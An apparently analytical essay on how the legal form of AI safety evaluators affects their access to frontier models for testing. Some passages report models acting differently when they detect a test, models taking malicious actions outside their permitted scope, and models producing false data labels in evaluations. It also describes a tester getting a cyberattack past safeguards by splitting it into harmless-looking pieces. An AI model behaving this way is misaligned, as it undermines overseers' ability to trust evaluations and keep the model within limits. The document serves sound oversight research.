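# How the legal form of a safety evaluator shapes its access to frontier models

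## The four legal forms and the meaning of access

A safety evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI developer's models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or designing biological weapons, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. The British government set up the first state-backed evaluator in 2023. Governments in North America, Europe and Asia followed, and several private organisations do similar work. They all study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of these models run only on servers their developers control, so an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, or a legal power to require access, before it can test much.

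Evaluators differ in legal form, meaning the kind of legal entity that an evaluator is or belongs to. The form determines who owns the evaluator, who may instruct it and which law covers its staff. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish a German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), but the government has yet to choose its permanent legal form, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The paper leans towards a state-owned company, mainly for its flexibility over pay and budgets. It is harder to tell whether legal form also changes what developers let an evaluator see, because "access" covers several different things and people often credit legal form with effects that have other causes.

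### What evaluators do, and why timing matters

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, set out four things to test: abilities that would help someone misuse a model, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of a system. The institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Such an evaluator can affect a release only through what it finds and whom it tells, so its findings are much less useful if they arrive after the release.

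That is the main reason for pre-deployment access, which means using a model before its developer releases it. There is also a technical reason. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the guardrails on a public version can hide what the model can do, and that query limits can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

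Both public and private evaluators have tested models before release. CAISI, the US government's evaluator within the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In September 2026, the American nonprofit METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

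Testing just before release may still be too late, because developers use their models internally long before the public can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught that year's AI-agent incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it was then preparing to work inside developers itself. But the argument seems right, because testing a finished model cannot uncover harm that an unfinished one has already done.

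### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) separates black-box access, where the tester sends queries and reads the answers, from white-box access to the model's inner workings. Grey-box access falls between the two and opens only part of those workings. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, code and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues build on this scheme and treat the time allowed for testing as a separate dimension.

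Ordinary queries are the shallowest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators work with the same public access as any user. Queries can reveal obvious abilities and some ways around the safeguards, but they are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and needs roughly 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance.

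A version with reduced safeguards lets testers measure abilities that refusals would hide. When a public model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse, so the tester can tell the difference. The developer can also switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Reduced safeguards matter most for tests of weapons-related and hacking skills, and NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards.

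Reasoning traces are the text a model produces while working towards an answer. They can show that a model failed a task because it held back rather than because it lacked the ability, and they sometimes contain dangerous plans that don't appear in the final answer. Their value depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes "evaluation awareness", some models' ability to tell a test from real use and behave better during the test. Apollo concludes that evaluators also need white-box access.

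With fine-tuning, the tester trains the model further on data it chooses. This can bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model could do if misused. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at the grey-box level, along with access to log-probabilities, the scores from which a model picks each next piece of text. Log-probabilities partly solve the sampling problem above, because the tester can calculate the chance of a particular answer instead of sampling until it appears. They also pose a risk to the developer, since outsiders have used them to work out details of a model's architecture.

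White-box access covers a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the internal signals that pass through the model as it computes. A tester can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or interfere with the signals and see whether a hidden behaviour appears. The developer can provide this access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Even so, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026. By contrast, CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without permission after its release in June 2026 because the developer had published the weights.

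Internal documents help the tester decide where to look and how far to trust the developer's claims. A list of the subjects in the training data suggests which dangerous abilities to expect. Full transcripts of the developer's tests can show whether a low score reflected a real limit or a weak attempt. Developers have usually shared far less. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that nothing in METR's findings contradicted OpenAI's internal results, which was helpful, but METR had to take the statement on trust.

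Access also depends on how long an evaluator has to test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a tester can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that failed, and would leave most of a large set of internal documents unread. The case also offers a little evidence about legal form, since both evaluators had less than a week although AISI was part of a government department and Apollo was then a nonprofit project.

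Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

- Level 1 is black-box access, including helpful-only versions and reasoning traces, with minimal information and at least 20 business days.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods.
- Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days.

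They interpret the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, as requiring at least Level 1.

The newest arrangement, the embedded assessment, goes beyond all three. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes it as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that frontier companies committed to this in September 2026. Practice is at an early stage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in all. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the result falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had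 promised. The word "scoped" gives this argument some support, because it suggests that the access is limited.

### The four forms

A departmental unit is part of a ministry or executive agency and has no legal personality, so it cannot make a contract in its own name. Its parent body contracts for it, usually through an official with delegated authority. The minister or agency head may give it instructions, and public-service law covers its regular staff. The AI Security Institute is one such unit, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though it tells recruits that it can "operate like a startup".

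CAISI has the same form and is also open to instruction. When NIST announced CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce. Instructions may also bypass the formal hierarchy. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former officials who said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

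A legislature creates a statutory body by an act that sets its functions and usually makes it a legal person. It has no shareholders. The act determines how far ministers may instruct it, which ranges from a great deal to almost not at all. The body normally signs its own contracts, and the act decides whether its staff are public servants or ordinary employees. A government unit can have its own act without becoming a statutory body in this sense. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but CAISI would remain a departmental unit unless Congress also gave it a separate legal existence.

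A state-owned company is a company under private law whose shares the state holds. Its managing director signs its contracts, and its staff have private employment contracts, though conditions attached to public funding may still limit their pay. The German version, the GmbH, is not automatically more independent of ministers than a departmental unit. Pralle and colleagues note that the federal government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Any real independence would have to come from the company's articles of association or from a special act.

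A nonprofit is a private organisation that has no owners and may not distribute profits. Its board directs it, it signs its own contracts, and ordinary employment law covers its staff. Donors can attach conditions to their grants and can stop giving, but they have no other right to give it orders. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR in a US tax-exempt category whose recognised purposes include "testing for public safety". METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it discloses that they give it large amounts of free model usage. AISI is among its funders, and METR also has a small contract with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A private evaluator can therefore depend partly on public money without any government being able to instruct it as it would its own unit.

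### Existing evaluators and their forms

Several evaluators do not fit neatly into one of the four forms, and Apollo Research no longer fits any of them. It began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to others. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo said that as a nonprofit it could not easily meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). Outside investors now hold stakes in it, and it has reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission before other considerations.

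AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a US nonprofit but only marginally an evaluator. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", though it plans some pilot audits.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that set up equivalents of the British institute. The entries below for those five countries and Australia describe the arrangements their governments announced in 2024 and 2025, which may have changed since.

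| Evaluator | Host | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Departmental unit | Active, with over 100 technical staff |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Departmental unit | Active under an acting director; renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026 |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Departmental unit | Active, as a supervisor with enforcement functions |
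| DE-AISI (Germany) | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) | None of its own yet | First phase running in Berlin; permanent form open |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit within a statutory body | Launched in 2024 |
| South Korea's institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit within a state-funded research institute | Launched in 2024 |
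| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Unit within a university | Designated in 2024 |
| Canada's institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Departmental unit; a nonprofit runs part of the research | Launched in 2024 |
| France's institute (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Network of existing state bodies, with no legal personality | Launched in 2025 |
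| Australia's institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Departmental unit | Announced in 2025 |
| METR | None | Nonprofit | Active |
| Apollo Research | None | Public benefit corporation | Active; changed form in January 2026 |
| AVERI | None | Nonprofit | Active, mainly as a think tank |

None of these evaluators is a state-owned company. Any claim about how that form would affect access to frontier models therefore rests on analogy.

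### What legal form does not settle

Brundage and colleagues observed that, up to December 2025, the few experiments with deeper access had mostly involved government institutes. AISI and CAISI are both departmental units, but they share other features that could explain their access. Both belong to governments that developers have reasons to please, and both can call on people with access to state secrets. If AISI became a state-owned company and nothing else changed, the party to its contracts and the law that covers its staff would be different, but much of what matters to a developer would stay the same.

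Changing an evaluator's legal form would not by itself change its power to compel access. An evaluator can demand a model only if a law allows it, and a legislature can give or deny that power to a body of almost any form. For example, the AI Office and AISI are both departmental units, but AISI relies on developers' consent, while the European Commission, to which the AI Office belongs, has enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

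A regulator applies rules and can impose consequences on those who break them, but a body can have the power to demand evidence without doing either. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena evidence about an air crash but does not write the aviation rules. The line is less clear for DE-AISI, whose mandate is purely non-regulatory but whose first staff and facilities come from the BSI and the BNetzA, which both have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may hesitate to share a model if they fear that the BNetzA could use what it learns to ask the Commission to act against them. Strict limits on sharing developers' confidential information with the regulator could ease that fear even if DE-AISI remained a departmental unit, whereas turning it into a company would not remove the fear if the company still passed that information on.

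An evaluator's nationality matters because many of the leading developers are American. CAISI and AISI have the same legal form, but only CAISI is part of those developers' home government. If a US company or the US government restricted foreign testing, a British company would count as foreign just as a British directorate would.

Finally, security clearance is permission for particular people and premises to handle classified information. According to the British founding document, "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. That is too strong if it means only a departmental unit can do the work, since governments routinely clear private contractors. A government evaluator's work is not necessarily classified, either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*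 assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers separately provide for testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part.

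## Access by voluntary agreement

AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research have all tested unreleased models with the developers' agreement, but none of them can require access. Their access depends on what the developer is willing to offer and how much of that it still provides as the launch date approaches. If legal form affects access, the effect should be easiest to see in these voluntary agreements, because the developer is free to treat a government directorate, a nonprofit and a company differently.

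### Who signs, and what they sign

An evaluator's legal form determines who signs its access agreement. NIST or the Department of Commerce has to sign for CAISI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for AISI, while METR and Apollo sign for themselves. DE-AISI could sign for itself if Germany gave it legal personality, and would otherwise need a federal authority to sign.

Governments and developers have mostly arranged voluntary access through memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which state what two parties intend to do. MOUs are usually not binding, so neither side can sue the other for falling short. In May 2026, a spokesperson said the U.S. government's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

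US federal laboratories have another option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created it in 1986 to let these laboratories do joint research with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the company, though the company may pay the laboratory. NIST counts as a federal laboratory, so it could put CAISI's work under a CRADA. AISI has no equivalent, and METR could join a CRADA only as the outside party. This difference in paperwork comes from belonging to a US federal laboratory, so a departmental unit elsewhere in the US government might not have the option.

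Private evaluators can sign ordinary contracts, which courts can enforce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively) describes some of the people who attacked those safeguards as "contracted external testers".

A contract is the legally stronger document, but this probably doesn't matter much. Suppose a developer promises an evaluator ten days with a model and delivers three. The evaluator could sue, but it would struggle to put a price on the seven lost days, and the developer would have little reason to invite it back. An evaluator that wants access to next year's models has to keep the developer's goodwill, whichever document it signed.

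### What each side provides

An agreement has to settle which version of the model the evaluator sees, with which safeguards, for how long, and with how much background information.

The version an evaluator tests matters because a model keeps changing until shortly before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model that Apollo tested as "near-final", whereas the people who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons mostly used an earlier version without its safeguards. Testing an early version lets the evaluator start sooner but leaves some doubt about whether the findings hold for the released model.

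An evaluator may also need access to several versions of a model at once. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had a helpful-only version of Astra, a pre-release version and two configurations with safeguards. It could therefore measure both what Astra can do in biology and how well the safeguards limit it.

The most obvious benefit to developers is that evaluators find faults before the public does. While testing Astra, AISI noticed that the ordinary user interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80 per cent missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Anyone relying on those summaries to catch misbehaviour would have missed a lot. NIST likewise lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. The four private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards had to submit full records of their attacks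 so that OpenAI could reproduce them and fix the weaknesses.

Some of this voluntary access also has a legal motive. Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU code of practice. It uses their input in its risk judgements and release decisions. But a developer that needs an outside opinion for compliance can still choose whom to ask, so an individual evaluator cannot demand access.

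### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes them as covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five.

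The agreements provide for testing before and after release, and for joint research. NIST says they are worded flexibly enough to allow rapid responses as AI advances. This flexibility is useful when a new kind of risk appears. It also suggests that the agreements don't promise CAISI a fixed number of days with each model, although this is not clear from NIST's announcement.

Under the secretary of commerce, CAISI has become the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. This saves a developer from negotiating with several agencies. A developer that gives CAISI access may also be giving access to evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes from the agencies concerned with AI and national security. A nonprofit could not offer a developer a single point of contact with the government, but a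 statutory body or a state-owned company could if the government gave it that role.

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month over the 21 months since the first agreements. The count doesn't measure pre-deployment access, because it includes assessments made after release and NIST does not break it down. Some of the work may have needed no agreement. Axios mentions that CAISI published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, whose developer releases its models' weights. The count shows that CAISI is busy and that developers have let it see at least some models that nobody else outside could use, but not how early it saw them or how deeply it could look.

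Both CAISI, a government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, have received models with reduced safeguards. SecureBio's was a helpful-only version of Astra. Such access seems to depend on the subject of the test, regardless of who employs the evaluator.

Classified testing, which CAISI's agreements also allow, is closer to a true advantage of government. A tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, and can't type that information into an ordinary commercial interface. A private contractor could do this work only if a government gave it a security clearance and shared the information.

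### AISI's agreements

AISI relies on the developers' goodwill. It too has no power to compel access, and only legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has obtained considerable access through voluntary agreement. It tells recruits that it has "priority access to top models", a promotional claim that the developers' own publications mostly support. Between November 2025 and September 2026, AISI tested at least Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 for Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. It also has a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that expands an existing collaboration. Joint research does not commit the developer to provide each new model for testing, but it probably helps AISI get access because it gives the developer's own scientists a reason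 to want AISI involved.

Developers keep inviting AISI to evaluate their models, though it can't compel them to do anything, partly because it has developed tests that are expensive to build. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow hacking tasks and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. It failed in a simulated industrial control system, which no model had yet beaten.

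AISI also runs the same tests on rival developers' models. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. OpenAI could not easily have made that comparison because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic included AISI's cyber-range results alongside its own tests in the system card for Opus 5. All of this depends on money, staff and a few years of practice, rather than on AISI being a directorate of a ministry.

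However, voluntary access did not give AISI everything it needed to evaluate GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the issue, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

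Transformer overstates slightly in arguing that this left the public with only OpenAI's word, since people outside OpenAI did some of the checking. But OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the results, and AISI could not delay the release to repeat its tests. The same weakness showed on a larger scale in autumn 2026, when AISI lost its early access for 17 days after a request from the White House.

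### Private evaluators, and who pays them

METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how much a nonprofit can obtain by agreement. METR had access to the model for 10 business days through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the controls on it, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. METR also used a source of information that it could not disclose.

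This is much more than the single sentence of reassurance that OpenAI once gave METR about its internal results. METR said that it based its conclusions mainly on what Anthropic told it and on background knowledge of earlier models, supplemented by a small number of its own tests. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model still lacked an expert's research judgement. METR did not try to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR learned more than it would have from queries alone, but it also depended more on Anthropic's honesty.

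The contracted testers had a narrower job. Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1 despite its safeguards. It never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

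In this case METR, which takes no money from AI companies, received much more information than Trajectory Labs, even though Trajectory Labs was under contract. This is probably because the two had different tasks. A tester who attacks a model's safeguards should see roughly what an attacker would see, while one who judges whether the model could automate research needs to know how the developer uses it.

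METR refuses developers' money as a matter of policy, although a US nonprofit may legally charge fees for its services. Apollo is a for-profit company with outside investors, so it needs income, and frontier developers are obvious customers. Readers therefore have a reason to want to know who paid for a given test, but OpenAI names five outside evaluators in the Astra card without giving the financial terms for any of them. Apollo's need for income doesn't show that it softens its findings, and its remarks on Astra, discussed below, were not especially favorable to OpenAI's timetable.

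State evaluators avoid this problem as long as they are publicly funded. But public funding is again a matter of policy, since a CRADA allows a company to pay a government laboratory for joint work. A state-owned company could be funded by a public grant or by fees from developers, and that choice would affect its independence more than its legal form would.

### How long evaluators get

Time is the easiest part of access to compare, because developers and evaluators sometimes publish it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest collection of these figures. Its author, miclchen, compiled it with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it against the original documents. It includes only cases with a published duration, so it may not represent the whole industry. Most figures in the table below come from this collection, and the rest come from the September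 2026 system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Astra.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Published time with each model |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | GPT-4.5: 7 days; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about a week; o3 and o4-mini: 15 days; GPT-5: three weeks; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks; Mythos 5.1: 10 business days |
| AISI | Departmental unit | Claude Sonnet 4.5: under a week; Opus 4.5: 8 days; Opus 4.6: 3 working days |
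| CAISI | Departmental unit | Opus 4.5: one week; Opus 4.6: one week |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit project until January 2026, then public benefit corporation | Claude Sonnet 4.5: under a week; GPT-6 Astra: 3 days |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | GPT-5.5: 8 days |

On these figures, the nonprofit METR had longer access than either government body. METR's longest access periods were with OpenAI in 2025, while all the published figures for AISI and CAISI concern Anthropic's models, so the gap may just reflect how the two developers plan their launches. It probably does not mean that developers prefer nonprofits.

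The spread within each row is more informative. METR's access ranged from 7 days to three weeks while its legal form stayed the same. Anthropic gave AISI 8 days with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6 less than three months later, in February 2026. AISI's legal form did not cause that drop, and launch schedules are the most likely explanation. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and AISI received that model seven days before launch.

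Only METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came close to the 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so even in this case it had less than a week to act on the results.

### The same model in different hands

It is fairer to compare evaluators that tested the same model. The Astra card is the most useful for this because it covers a state evaluator and several private ones. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds two private evaluators with very different tasks.

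| Model | Evaluator | Time | Access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI (departmental unit) | "Limited", no figure | Raw reasoning | Malicious actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and in 2 of 500 under clearer rules |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research (public benefit corporation) | 3 days | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for 2 of the days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs; too little evidence to judge the model's alignment |
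| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio (nonprofit) | Not stated | Helpful-only, pre-release and safeguarded versions | Highest score it had seen on a virology test; safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests they should refuse |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular (private security lab) | Not stated | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed private organisations | Not stated | Grey-box interface that showed where the safeguards blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
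| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR (nonprofit) | 10 business days | Visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire and staff interview | Probably unable to automate research projects of several weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs (public benefit corporation) | About 74 hours of work | Model with its safeguards on | No complete cyberattack from the model alone |

Each evaluator in the Astra rows seems to have received roughly the access its task required, and the rows don't show the state evaluator ranking above the others. AISI and Apollo both saw the model's reasoning. SecureBio had the helpful-only version, and the unnamed organisations could watch the safeguards at work in a way that ordinary users can't. OpenAI explains their access partly by long-standing relationships, since testers who return for each launch get to know its policies and systems.

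Not all the evaluators had enough time to test Astra. AISI, a government directorate, could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools over many steps. Apollo, a private company, also had a short testing period. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra remarked in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. For both reasons, Apollo thought it could conclude little either way from the low rate of misbehaviour.

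One difference suggests that OpenAI gave the state evaluator better access. Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5, two models back, because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on how readable its reasoning is and how well the model can control it. AISI could hardly have done this without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so OpenAI had apparently shown it to AISI but not to Apollo. This may be because AISI belongs to a government, or because of its size, its security or its earlier work with OpenAI, but we can't tell which from the card.

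Claude Opus 4.6 is a second case with both kinds of evaluator. CAISI had a one-week window and AISI had 3 working days, although both are departmental units. For Opus 4.5, AISI had longer, with 8 days compared with a week for CAISI. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February, and has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than those dates imply. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken a significant amount of time, according to the system card as quoted by miclchen.

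These comparisons are rough. AISI, with its large technical staff, can do more in three days than a small team can. The sources also measure testing time differently, in calendar days, working days, hours of labour or "windows" that may include days without access. Developers write the system cards, which may leave out some outside testing. OpenAI gave CAISI, AISI, Irregular and Apollo their own sections in the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, but the main part of the Astra card five months later has no section on CAISI. This omission is only weak evidence that CAISI lacked access, because it may have tested Astra on terms that prevented publication of the results.

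The comparisons also include only one kind of state evaluator, the departmental unit. Apollo comes closest to an experiment, because it changed its legal form in January 2026 but not its field of work. It had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 while it was a nonprofit project. After it became a public benefit corporation, it had too little time to assess Opus 4.6 formally, and later had three days with Astra. Its access became much deeper only with the embedded assessment at OpenAI, which followed frontier companies' September 2026 commitment. That commitment explains the deeper access better than the change of legal form eight months earlier.

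## Access by legal power, and its effect on trust

The AI Office can legally demand access to models, whereas AISI and CAISI have to rely on developers' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Developers' duties under the AI Act had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

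The EU amended the Act shortly before that date with the Digital Omnibus. This package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, and the Commission's consolidated text marks no changes in the articles on information requests, evaluations and fines.

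### A compelled evaluation, step by step

The European Commission normally starts by asking a developer for information. *Article 91*, as the Commission publishes it, allows it to request the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before the formal request is sent, the AI Office may discuss the matter with the developer in a "structured dialogue". If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can send another, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

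The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a model. The office can test a model to check compliance if the developer's answers were insufficient. It can also test one to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports the office. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

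When the AI Office investigates systemic risk, it can ask for access to a model without a failed information request first. If the panel raised an alert about a model that could attack power grids, for example, the Office could ask for access immediately. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, which is true of compliance checks but not of these investigations.

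Legal power can give an evaluator very deep access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work, lets the European Commission request access to source code, model weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. This goes beyond the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues, and is closer to what developers promised outside assessors in September 2026.

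Two of the regulation's smaller provisions address ways a developer could spoil a test. The Commission may set minimum speeds for the interface. Otherwise, a developer could technically grant access through an interface that answers one query a minute, and a tester who needed 30,000 samples to find a rare behaviour would wait three weeks. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity. In a voluntary test, the developer can often see the questions and could in principle train its next model to pass them.

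The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a list it draws up after an open call, or through public procurement. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contract the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also have adequate information security and accept the Act's secrecy rule.

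None of these criteria excludes an evaluator simply for being a nonprofit or a company. But the rule on contracts is awkward for private evaluators, because those with the most experience of frontier models gained it through agreements with developers. Trajectory Labs worked for Anthropic under contract, and Apollo has agreed to place staff inside OpenAI. Even METR accepts free use of developers' models. The Commission has to weigh such ties but may still appoint an expert who has them. If it applied the criteria strictly, it would have few experienced testers to choose from.

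A developer may object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot choose the replacement. By contrast, developers choose the tester when they commission outside testing to show compliance.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine even if its model would have passed the test. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information or access as to breaking the Act's other rules, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

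Fines are slow, though. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Contesting a fine would do little to delay a launch planned for next week. In urgent cases, if a developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. The Act also lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

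### How the Commission has used these powers

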